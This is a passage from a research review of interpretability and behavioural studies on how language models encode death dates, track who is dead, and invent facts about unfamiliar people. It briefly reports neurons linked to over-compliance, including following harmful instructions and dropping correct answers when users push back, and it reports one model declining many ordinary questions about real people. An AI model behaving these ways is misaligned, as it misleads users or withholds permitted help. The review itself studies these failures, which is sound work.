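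Averaging the vectors that enter Llama-2's first layer over all the tokens of a name gave an R² of only 0.52, about the same as the static embeddings, so the rise to 0.78 must come from processing in the model's layers. Much of that processing may be identifying the person, since static vectors improved by a similar amount when Barenholtz supplied the person's identity.

### Missing blocks of years

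The language models did better than every static baseline in one test. Barenholtz sorted the figures by year of death into five blocks of roughly equal size, trained a probe on four and had it predict the fifth. Each block covers at least two centuries, so this is harder than Gurnee and Tegmark's test, which left out a single century. The table shows the median error in years for each block and, in the last row, the R² for all five sets of predictions combined.

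| Deaths left out of training | GloVe | Word2Vec | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 644 | 647 | 538 | 509 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 174 | 204 | 191 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 156 | 138 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 183 | 210 | 133 | 97 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 398 | 413 | 328 | 337 |
| R² over all blocks | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The entity vectors, which had nearly matched Llama-2 on the ordinary test, had the lowest R² here, at −0.27. A probe on static vectors seems to learn which associations go with which period, and those associations help little with a period missing from its training data. The language models' activations contain something that carries over better, which is the best evidence in the study that the models represent time in a way that fixed associations do not.

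The advantage is limited. An R² of 0.19 is far below the 0.78 that Llama-2 reached when every period appeared in training. The low errors for 1386 to 1599 mean little, because the median year of death falls in that block and a probe that gave everyone a date near the middle would also do well. The block from 1600 to 1814 is more informative, and Llama-2's error there was about half of GloVe's. But when Barenholtz left deaths since 1815 out of training, the period of any recent obituary, Llama-2's typical error was more than three centuries.

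Barenholtz tested no language model larger than Llama-2-7B and acknowledges that larger ones may generalise better. Barenholtz recommends that researchers who report a decoding result also run static embeddings on the same items, and that they look for items whose surrounding words would predict the wrong value of the property. One example would be a classicist who died in 1950 but whose name mostly appears alongside ancient Greek words.

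There seems to be no published reply to Barenholtz yet, and the original interpretation is still in use. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) cite Gurnee and Tegmark's result as evidence of grounded representations and present their own findings as further support. They used commercial embedding models to turn whole texts, including State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, into single vectors. They subtracted the vectors of late texts from those of early ones to get a time axis, and found that the texts' positions along it gave a fairly accurate chronological order. For a set of news articles, they compared the result with that of an axis built from randomly chosen dates. That comparison can rule out noise but not word associations, since a speech that mentions the Soviet Union is easy to date from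 its vocabulary.

### Changing the year inside the model

A static embedding does not produce answers, so Barenholtz's comparison cannot account for experiments in which researchers edit a date inside a model and its answer changes. Heinzerling and Inui (2024) did this with birth years in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They used partial least squares regression to find a few directions in activation space along which activations vary closely with the birth year the model gave when asked, whether or not that year was correct. Seven directions were enough to predict Llama-2-13B's answers with an R² of 0.91. Death years were also predictable, with an R² of at least 0.79.

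They then asked the model when the philosopher Karl Popper was born. Without edits, it correctly answered 1902. As they added increasing multiples of one of these directions to the activations, the answer moved to 1929, 1957, 1968 and 2012. When they subtracted the direction, the answer fell to the 1880s. One would expect these shifts if the model looked up a birth year at that point and the edit changed it.

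El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, applied the method to questions about who died first, such as whether Einstein died before Newton. Llama-3-8B answered about 75% of these correctly with the best of ten phrasings, but its accuracy was close to chance with half of the others. The researchers limited their analysis to people whose dates the model could give correctly. Five directions in the activations at each name predicted the year of death with an R² above 0.8.

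They shifted the activations of the second person in each question along the main direction and counted how often the answer changed:

effect = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f′(xᵢ)]

Here f(xᵢ) is the original answer to question i, f′(xᵢ) is the answer after the edit, and the bracket is 1 if they differ. In roughly the first half of the layers, the edit changed more answers than a shift in a random direction. So the model uses something along this direction to compare when people died. But the measure counts every changed answer, including those that changed the wrong way. Unlike the Popper experiment on births, it does not establish that shifting a person's represented death date later makes the model answer as if the person had died later.

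### How a timeline can come from word statistics

These edits suggest that a model arranges years along something like a line. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for this line in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often the names of two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, so January and March occur together about as often as April and June. The researchers prove that this kind of regularity makes word embeddings arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a smooth curve. Their predictions matched the geometry they measured in large language models.

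The arrangement survived when they removed every sentence that contained two months. They show that such robustness follows if a hidden variable controls which words occur together, because many other word pairs still carry traces of it. For the months, this variable could be the season, since "January" also appears near "snow" and "June" near "holidays".

This makes Gurnee and Tegmark's contrast between statistics and the real world less sharp. People write about events that happen in time, and this shapes the word statistics, so a model that learns the statistics well can pick up the order of those events. The same could apply to people, since when someone lived influences which other names and things appear near their name. But Karkada and colleagues' result concerns months, years and places, and a model could learn the order of the years without learning which year a given person died.

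### Models trained on text up to a given date

Historical figures are a poor test of whether a model has retained a particular death, because the period they are associated with already narrows down the date. A better test is someone who died a few years after their biography was written. The biography describes a living person, so the model can only have learned of the death from other text.

Murugaboopathy, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis*. They wanted to use language models to analyse documents written before an experiment, but were concerned that the models would add knowledge of what happened afterwards. For the test, they used three versions of ChronoGPT, a family of language models trained only on text up to a cut-off date, with cut-offs at the end of 2007, 2014 and 2024.

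The test used old versions of Wikipedia biographies, 76 from 2007 and 184 from 2014, whose subjects were alive at the time but died later. A linear probe was used to predict the year of death from each model's activations on this text. A model with a 2007 cut-off cannot contain information about the later deaths, so any success with it must come from clues in the biography, such as the person's age. If a model with a 2024 cut-off does better on the same text, the difference may come from knowledge of the deaths.

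The table gives the probe's rank correlation and AUC. The rank correlation is 1 if the probe puts the deaths in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. The AUC measures how well the probe tells later deaths from earlier ones, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Biographies | Model's cut-off | Rank correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from 2007 | 2007 | −0.39 | 0.56 |
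| 76 from 2007 | 2014 | −0.24 | 0.68 |
| 76 from 2007 | 2024 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| 184 from 2014 | 2014 | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| 184 from 2014 | 2024 | −0.07 | 0.42 |

None of the rank correlations is positive. In the smaller group, the AUC rises with later cut-offs, as it would if the newer models had retained some of the deaths, but in the larger group it falls below chance. The results give no reliable evidence that the newer models recalled when these people died, and little evidence that any of the models could predict the year of death from the biography.

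Murugaboopathy and colleagues included a control to check that the probe could work. When they wrote the year of death at the beginning of the biography, the rank correlation rose to about 0.98. When they wrote it at the end, the result was exactly the same as without it, because they averaged the activations of only the first 16 tokens, which later text cannot affect. Some of the Wikipedia pages also began with formatting code, so the 16 tokens could include material from before the person's name. The probe would have missed a record of the death that became active only later in the text.

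The task also required much finer distinctions than Gurnee and Tegmark's. The deaths fell within a few years of each other, so the probe's average error was under two years even though it found no order among them. Barenholtz also found almost no ordering within decades for historical figures, with a correlation of 0.02 for Llama-2-7B. A model could have a rough record of when someone died, or a definite record that they had died, and still fail this test.

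Murugaboopathy and colleagues then tested whether a probe could detect the effect of a single record of a death on a model. They trained a small add-on to a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on each of two sets of texts. The sets differed in one record, which gave an invented person's year of death as 2031 in one set and 2041 in the other. They made thousands of copies of the two resulting models with random noise in the add-on's weights. They then used a probe to predict which year had been in a copy's training text, based on the copy's activations as it processed a biography of the invented person that mentioned neither year.

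At the lowest noise level, the probe was right 92.8% of the time, although even this much noise badly damaged the model's ability to predict text. The probe still identified the year with 90.7% accuracy when the researchers gave the copies a biography of someone other than the invented person. The record had shifted the model's activations in general, so the probe could tell the two models apart without detecting whose death it was.

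## Whether models keep track of who is dead

A person who has died learns nothing about later events and does nothing more. A model could give the right year for Marie Curie's death without applying this, and write as though she might comment on the next election. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by having language models play dead people and asking them about events that happened after those people died.

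### Questions about later presidents

Bai and colleagues chose 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, including Curie, Albert Einstein and Marilyn Monroe. They told a model to play one of these figures and to output only the answer to each question. They asked it to name either a US president by number, such as the 41st, or the president in a given year, from 30 years before the character's death to 30 years after.

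The researchers expected a model playing a character to answer questions about the character's lifetime and to abstain on anything later. They tested four models current in early 2025: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4.1-nano and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without a role to play, the models answered every question correctly.

When role-playing, the models seldom abstained. Llama abstained on 18.7% of the questions about events after the character's death, and Claude on 9.6%. Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano abstained on fewer than 3% of questions of any kind. Llama often abstained and answered in the same reply, so it still answered 93.8% of the after-death questions. When it played Marie Curie, who died in 1934, and was asked to name the 46th president, it first replied that it did not know. It then replied that her husband, who died in 1906, had told her it was Joe Biden.

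If a model kept track of the death, its abstention rate should have jumped from zero to 100% at the year of death. Claude's rate rose gradually in the years after the death, Llama's rose less, and the other two models answered throughout.

### Probes for being dead

To find out why, Bai and colleagues trained linear probes to tell 1,000 dead people from 1,000 living ones. The probes received the activations at the last token of a short prompt, either "Tell me something about [name]" or "You are [name]". The researchers also asked the model direct questions. The table shows the results for Llama.

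| Test | Asked about the person | Playing the person |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for dead or alive | nearly 100% | about 85% |
| "Dead or alive?" | 100% | 88.9% |
| Year of death | about 91% | 84% |

Near-perfect accuracy from a name alone is impressive, but the study does not settle the decoding test because it has no baseline of static word embeddings. Telling older figures from contemporary ones would probably not produce accuracy that high, since most of the 1,000 dead people had died so recently that the researchers had to leave them out of a later experiment.

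Bai and colleagues conclude from the lower score in role-play that the model does not reliably encode death while it plays a character. But the prompts also differ in whether the model must soon choose between "is" and "was". A request for information about someone calls for a biography, which requires that choice almost at once. "You are Marie Curie" does not require it, so the information that she is dead may be present at her name but absent from the last token, which is the only one the probe received.

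"Dead" may also not be the right label when a model is playing a role. A character who answers questions is alive within the fiction, so an actor playing Curie could reasonably say "alive" if asked whether she was dead or alive.

Bai and colleagues also used probes to test whether the model represents a person as alive or dead in a given year. They added a year to the prompt, from 1 to 30 years before or after the person's death, and trained a separate probe for each distance. The probes did worse the closer the year was to the death, whether or not the model was role-playing the person. Each distance had only 466 examples, about 370 of them for training, which is few for a probe with thousands of weights. Llama could also state most of these people's years of death when asked. The results therefore show that a linear probe on the prompt does not find the exact year of death, but the model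 may still be able to retrieve it.

A model could also learn that someone is dead without learning where they died. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) relies on this difference in a task that asks for people's places of death. About 40% of the people in the task are still alive, so the method first has the model complete a sentence stating whether the person is alive or dead as of 1 July 2026. It asks for a place only if the model is confident that the person is dead. The paper splits the task on the grounds that whether a person is alive is much more widespread in text than where they died.

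### Which step fails

According to Bai and colleagues, to abstain at the right point a model has to date the event in the question, recall the year the character died, and compare the two. They consider dating the event easy, since half of their question types state the year. They think models probably fail to recall the death year, and they take the weaker dead-or-alive probe as a sign that the comparison is unreliable too.

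An imprecise death year would explain why abstention changes gradually. Suppose the model's record of the year is off by a random amount that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the model compares the two dates perfectly. For a question about a year i years after the death, the chance that it correctly treats the character as dead is

P(i) = Φ(i/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 10 years, P is 54% one year after the death, 84% after ten years and 99.9% after thirty. Near the death, the model would do little better than guess, as the probes did.

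But this does not explain why the models abstained so rarely. With the same σ, a model that compared the dates and acted on the result would abstain on more than 85% of questions about the 30 years after a death. Llama abstained on only 18.7% of after-death questions, although it gave the correct year of death 84% of the time in role. Poor recall can therefore explain only a small part of the shortfall, so either the model usually does not compare the dates or it compares them and answers anyway.

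Bai and colleagues then gave the models a stricter prompt, which included the character's year of death and instructions to compare it with the year of the event and abstain if the event came later. Llama's abstention rate on after-death questions rose by 75.5 percentage points to about 94%, and Claude's rose by 88.4 points to 98%. Gemma's rose by 66.1 points and GPT-4.1-nano's by 87.4. So the models can make the comparison when told to. Because the prompt supplied the year and the rule together, the experiment does not separate their effects.

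### Role-play as a licence to answer

A model may represent Marie Curie as dead and still answer because the role-play seems to allow it. People playing a historical figure at a school event often do the same. The original prompt supports this reading, since it contained an instruction to output only the answer and no limit on what the character knew.

Bai and colleagues allow for this possibility. They describe another plausible pattern, in which the character always answers, as accurately as the model would outside the role, and say some users might prefer it. Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano seem to follow this pattern. Bai and colleagues leave open which behaviour is desirable but argue that the models fall short of either, because role-play also made their answers less accurate. Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 100% to 92%. Accuracy fell by about 8 points for both Gemma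 and GPT-4.1-nano, and very little for Claude.

The errors have little to do with death, since accuracy also fell when the models played six living people, including Taylor Swift and Tom Cruise. Bai and colleagues trained a probe to predict the year a question about a president referred to. For Llama, the probe's typical error rose from 2.6 years to 10.8 when the model was in role, but the order of the predicted years hardly changed. The researchers conclude that role-play shifts the model's timeline.

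Another of their results may even be a sign of good role-play. They asked yes-or-no questions about whether artworks, including songs and films, had come out in a given year. In role, Llama's accuracy fell from 85% to 38.6%. A character who died in 1934 has good reason to say "no" when asked whether a film came out in 1975, but the scoring would count that as an error if the film did come out that year.

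Permission is not the whole explanation, because models also overstep time limits outside role-play. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) gives an example in which a model must assume that it is 1 January 2011 and list five facts about the actress Emma Watson. The model listed her graduation from university in 2014 even though it noticed that this was too late, adding "(after the cutoff)". A model playing Curie might similarly register her death but not limit its reply to what she could have known.

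One way to separate the explanations would be to ask whether Curie could have known who was president in 1950, without asking the model to play a role. A model that understands what death implies should say no. No later version of Bai and colleagues' study seems to include such a test.

### Changes within a passage

The people in that study were dead before the conversation began. In a story or a news report, someone may be alive in one paragraph and dead in the next, and a model has to keep track of the change. Researchers have studied this ability with objects that move, fill up or disappear, but not with characters who die.

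Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) did much of the early work in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They further trained two older language models, BART and T5, on texts about beakers of coloured liquid or about a text-based game, then trained a linear probe to read each object's final state from the model's activations at the words that mention it. For the beakers, the probe on T5 got 75.5% of the final contents right, compared with 62.7% for a baseline that assumed nothing had changed. It got every beaker right in only 14.3% of passages, compared with none for the baseline.

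They also tested whether the model used this information by editing its activations. They wrote two texts that began with the same description of the beakers. The first beaker was then emptied in one text, and the second beaker in the other. They took the activations from the first text and replaced those for the second beaker with the ones from the other text. The combined activations should represent both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with that situation 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited texts. So the model did use the information, at least in very simple situations.

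Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, cite a later finding by Kim and Schuster that most of the probes' accuracy came from trivial cases. Their own study tested the models' answers and did not look inside the models. They wrote short stories in which people carry objects from place to place, then asked 48 people and a range of language models where an object had ended up. On open questions, human accuracy fell from 87.2% for the simplest stories to 65.0% for the most complex ones they read, while two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters made almost no errors. Models also did well when invented words replaced the objects' names, so they were not relying on where particular objects usually go.

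A model can give the right answer without keeping a running record. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how models handle texts that describe the contents of seven boxes and then add, remove or move objects. At the end of the text, just before the model had to name the contents of one box, they probed for the location of every object. For the objects mentioned in the text, the probe on CodeLlama-13B was right less than 30% of the time. A probe for whether an object was in the box being asked about was right nearly 90% of the time. The model seemed to collect the relevant information only once it was clear which box it had to describe.

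This differs from what Li and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the models are designed differently. BART and T5 process a whole input passage at once, so their activations for a beaker's first description can reflect what happens to the beaker later. CodeLlama, like the models behind chatbots, processes text from left to right and cannot revise earlier activations.

Removal is the operation most like a death. When an object was taken out of a box in the text, Tang and colleagues found a signal at the object's name that made the model less likely to mention the object anywhere. They could decode the removal more accurately at the box number, but deleting the signal there did not change the model's answers. Deleting it at the object's name made the object reappear in them. The model was therefore using the signal at the object's name, which did not record which box the object had come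 from.

This works in ordinary versions of the task because they have only one object of each kind. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three situations and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| What happens in the text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction removes an object from a box that does not contain it | 84% | 49% |
| An object is removed from one box, but another box holds one with the same name | 56% | 27% |
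| An object is removed and then put into a box again | 62% | 1% |

If models treat deaths in the same way, a report that one John Smith has died could make another John Smith in the same article seem dead to the model, and a correction to a premature obituary might have no effect. These are only analogies, and the problem with corrections may disappear in larger models, since the larger model almost never failed when an object returned.

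### Deaths after the training data end

A model cannot have learned of a death that happened after its training data were collected. ChatGPT's denial of Dick Cheney's death is one example, though only a personal anecdote. Abernathy, in *I asked ChatGPT what day Dick Cheney died*, adds that ChatGPT changed its answer after he sent a second link, to a Newsweek article that was free to read. It then gave the correct date of death and cited several news outlets.

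A model without access to news could still reason that an elderly person may have died since its training data were collected, but it would need some idea of how much time had passed. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. Each model's answers implied different current years for different facts, some matching the end of its training data and others several years earlier.

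*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) provides much stronger evidence than the Cheney exchange. It tested eight models, each with a search tool, on 2,078 deaths that occurred between February and June 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. For each death, it used a direct question and a request that did not name the person. For Tony Hoare, a computer scientist who died on 5 March 2026, the question was whether he was alive, and the request was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword to an anthology on programming languages.

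A model might leave Hoare out by chance, so they kept a request only if the model had recommended the dead person in all three attempts without search. They then tested each model on 200 requests with search turned on. The table shows the results for models using their own provider's search tool, at low and high reasoning settings. A direct answer counts as correct if it says the person has died, and a reply to a request counts as correct if it does not recommend them.

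| Model | Direct, low | Request, low | Direct, high | Request, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.0% | 58.5% | 96.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 57.5% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 54.0% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 21.0% | 30.0% | 100% | 72.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 85.0% | 32.5% | 86.0% | 34.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.0% | 58.5% | 98.5% | 64.5% |

Most of the models could find out that a person had died, yet they often recommended that person for future work. Phukan and colleagues ran the same test for people who had left public office, and the gap between how models handled direct questions and requests was usually smaller. They suggest that models are more likely to check whether someone still holds a post because officeholders change routinely.

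Missing information about the date cannot be the main cause. In a second set-up, all the models had the same search tool, and their instructions included the current date, the model's training cutoff and a direction to search before answering anything that might have changed. Claude Opus 4.7 still ran no search on 68% of the requests at the low setting, and it avoided the dead person only 26.5% of the time. When it searched at least twice, it avoided them 79% of the time.

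Phukan and colleagues also sorted the failures in this second set-up by cause. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and setting, at least three-quarters of the failures involving deaths occurred because the model had not run a search that could have revealed the death. In a minority of cases, the model found evidence of the death and recommended the person anyway. Unlike the models that played historical figures, these models usually left people out of plans for the future once they had found that those people were dead.

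## Recognising a name and inventing facts about a stranger

In February 2023, a colleague of Tony Polanco, who wrote about computing for the website Tom's Guide, used ChatGPT to look up journalists who cover games and technology. ChatGPT's output included the claim that Polanco had died in April 2021. Polanco checks the replies against his life in *WTF?! ChatGPT says that I'm dead* and finds that they had the correct names for a gaming site he had written for and the podcast he had hosted since 2012.

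When asked how Polanco had died, ChatGPT gave a new date, 13 September 2021, listed his age as 38 and described the cause as undisclosed. He was 41 at the time. When he and his colleagues told it he was alive, it produced an apology that attributed the mistake to reports of his death from around September 2021, when its training data ended. He knew of no such reports. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could search the web, described him as a living writer in wording close to that of his online profiles.

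The model gave two dates, so it probably had no record of the date. It could have said that it did not know, as chatbots sometimes do. Since 2024, researchers have found features in several models that help determine whether the model declines to answer or makes something up.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two sizes of Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the names in between. They then used published sparse autoencoders to find which features were active at the last token of each name. They gave each feature j a score:

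s_j = (share of known names on which j is active) − (share of unknown names on which j is active)

A score of 1 would mean a feature was active on every known name and no unknown ones. The researchers reversed the subtraction to find unknown-name features. They wanted features that worked for any kind of name, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four categories.

The best features were in the middle layers. One known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and one unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active on more of these titles than the known-name features.

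"Turquoise Submarine" is also an unlikely pair of words, so these features might only measure how often a name appeared in training. But they affect whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names in each category. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature at the end of the name and in the tokens that close the question, the model declined to answer nearly all the questions. When they removed that feature's direction from all the weights that could write to it, the model declined much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player.

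The edits were large, about twice the length of the activation vector, and they had less effect in the larger Gemma and in Llama-3.1-8B. But the autoencoders learned their features from the base model, before fine-tuning trained it to decline anything. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning used a distinction the model already represented.

The features also affect whether the model can retrieve facts. In ordinary recall, attention in the early layers combines the parts of a name at its last token. Later attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, copy facts about the person from that token to the position where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less even to a famous name.

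### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They mapped how features raised or lowered each other's activity on a single prompt, then changed some of the features to check the map. One prompt was an unfinished sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise. Outside a chat, the model completed the sentence with "pickleball". When the researchers put this as a question in a chat, the model replied with an apology and said it could not find a sports figure of that name.

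The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to the chat format activate them whatever the question is, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, activate them further. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates features specific to him, which activate more general features for known people and known answers. These general features inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball".

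When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies that suggested uncertainty. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features unexpectedly did not stop the model from answering about Jordan, and the edits that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

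They also examined an error the model made without any editing. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name one.

Karpathy's name activated several of the known-person and known-answer features, although less strongly than Jordan's. This was apparently enough to hold back the refusal, even though the model lacked the fact it needed. When the researchers suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model declined. Strengthening the known-answer features in the question about Batson made the model invent a paper for him too. The model recognised Karpathy correctly, but it seems to have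 treated a familiar name as a sign that it could answer.

### Familiarity without facts

The gap in the Karpathy case between recognising someone and knowing facts about them also appears in studies of larger sets of names. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four sizes of the Polish model Bielik about famous, obscure and invented people and cities, with 42 of each in every category. A probe on the activations at the end of the question, before the model answered, distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUC of at least 0.99 at every size.

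Knowledge of the facts depended much more on model size. The smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, while the largest did so for 19. Under more lenient grading, the numbers were 6 and 33. The four models together declined to answer only twice in 2,520 responses about athletes, even though most of the athletes were obscure or did not exist and the models' activations contained a clear signal of which names were unfamiliar.

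A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), compared the largest Bielik with three other models. Only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. It declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. This suggests that its developers trained it to be especially cautious about people.

Brzezinka then shifted Gemma's activations along a single direction, the difference between its average activations on famous names and on unfamiliar ones. Without the shift, the model declined to describe 24% of the famous athletes and 73% of the obscure and invented ones. A strong enough shift toward "unfamiliar" made it decline to describe all the famous athletes. With a strong enough shift toward "familiar", it never declined, and it wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist. Random shifts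 of the same size never produced a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense. The experiment covered only one model and one profession. Brzezinka also computed the direction from the same athletes used in the test, which may exaggerate the effect.

This study also tested whether the probes relied on spelling. A classifier that received only the spelling distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the probes, so the activations contain information beyond spelling. A classifier that used static word embeddings might come closer to the probes' performance.

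Many people are neither famous nor unknown to a model. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, gave 36 recent models the names of 4,685 people, organisations and products, each with a short description such as a job and field. They invited the models to answer "unknown". A model counted as recognising a name only if it stated a correct fact that it could not have guessed from the description. On average, 40% of the models recognised a given working researcher, 12% a given International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and 87% a given open-source software project.

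The models usually recalled less about independent creators than about the things they had made. Training data may likewise include plenty of text about a podcast but little about its host. Li and Shi also had models report on their own knowledge and concluded that these reports do not reflect what a model can recall.

### Neurons tied to single people and places

A model can register familiarity for any name, but to retrieve facts about Barack Obama, it also needs something that distinguishes him from other familiar people. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that make this kind of distinction in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

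They chose 200 well-known people, places and other entities and put each name into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They measured every neuron's activation a at the end of the name and compared it with the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on 399 unrelated prompts:

z = (a − μ) / σ

They then scored each neuron by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

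where the mean and standard deviation are over the prompts about one entity. The score is high for neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. With a mean z of 10, for instance, a neuron scores 50 if its standard deviation is 2 but only 20 if it is 5. They took the highest-scoring neuron as the candidate for that entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

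To test the candidates, they multiplied each neuron's activation by a negative number. For Obama's neuron, this lowered the model's recall of facts about him from 1 to 0.12, on a scale where 0 is roughly its performance with an unfamiliar name. Recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. They called a neuron trustworthy if suppressing it substantially lowered recall of facts about its own entity without disrupting the model in general. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed, including 26 of the 48 for people. The neurons for George Washington and Mark Twain failed.

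They also tried to supply a person's identity when the question didn't name them. They replaced the name with "X", set the activations there to an average over many entities, and then activated one entity's neurons. For 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, a correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time. When they activated no neurons, or another entity's, the figure was 1.8%. A single neuron was nearly always as effective as several. They chose the strength of the edit separately for each entity, so the result might be weaker with a fixed strength.

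The same neuron was the top candidate for most misspellings of Obama's name, and for other forms of the names of the FBI and Paris. This is evidence for the rewording test, since the neuron seems to follow the person or place when the name is written differently. In Gemma 2, by contrast, "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature. The two models may differ, or one model could both connect a misspelled name to the right person and register the name itself as unfamiliar.

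Some of these neurons are less specific than their labels. Yona and colleagues list the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy also share one. Those neurons may respond to a word that both names contain. The evidence was weaker and less consistent in the six other models they tested. They studied only popular entities, so it is unclear whether a model has a comparable neuron for a journalist it has rarely read about.

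The neuron for a person may give the model access to the fact that the person is dead, along with everything else about them. One could test this by activating Abraham Lincoln's neuron at "X" and seeing whether the model starts to write about X in the past tense.

### Neurons that predict invented answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that distinguish false answers from true ones, whoever or whatever the question is about. They had six models answer trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer while the model was writing the words of the answer:

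contribution of neuron j = ‖output of neuron j‖ / ‖output of the whole feed-forward layer‖

They then trained a classifier to predict from these contributions whether an answer was false, with a penalty that set most of its weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights, which they call H-Neurons, made up 0.001% to 0.035% of the total. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on new trivia questions and on questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The figures in brackets are for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

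| Model | Trivia questions | Invented things |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The neurons did well in most models, although the classifier had learned from ordinary trivia. In Llama-3.1-8B, they did worse than random neurons on invented things.

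Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As they increased the factor, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, and to repeat misleading claims from the prompt. The models also followed harmful instructions more often and were more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected. One of the exceptions was a small Gemma model, which first agreed with users more and then less. The researchers concluded that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when doing so is inaccurate or unsafe. None of these tests directly measured whether the neurons make a model invent facts about people.

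The neurons seem to form before fine-tuning. A classifier trained on a chat model's neurons also predicted false answers in the corresponding base model, and in most models fine-tuning changed these neurons less than others. Gao and colleagues attribute the neurons to the main phase of training, which rewards a plausible next word whether or not it is true.

Later studies cast doubt on whether there is a small, fixed set of hallucination neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested the method on six subjects, including law, finance and science, in five models. The classifiers had an AUC of 0.78 on the subject they were trained on and 0.56 on the others, only slightly better than guessing. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that such neurons predict false answers and that suppressing them changes a model's accuracy more than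 suppressing random ones. But the neurons it found were only a sample of a larger group that carries the same information, and no neuron appeared in the results for all three question sets.

### What may happen with a half-familiar name

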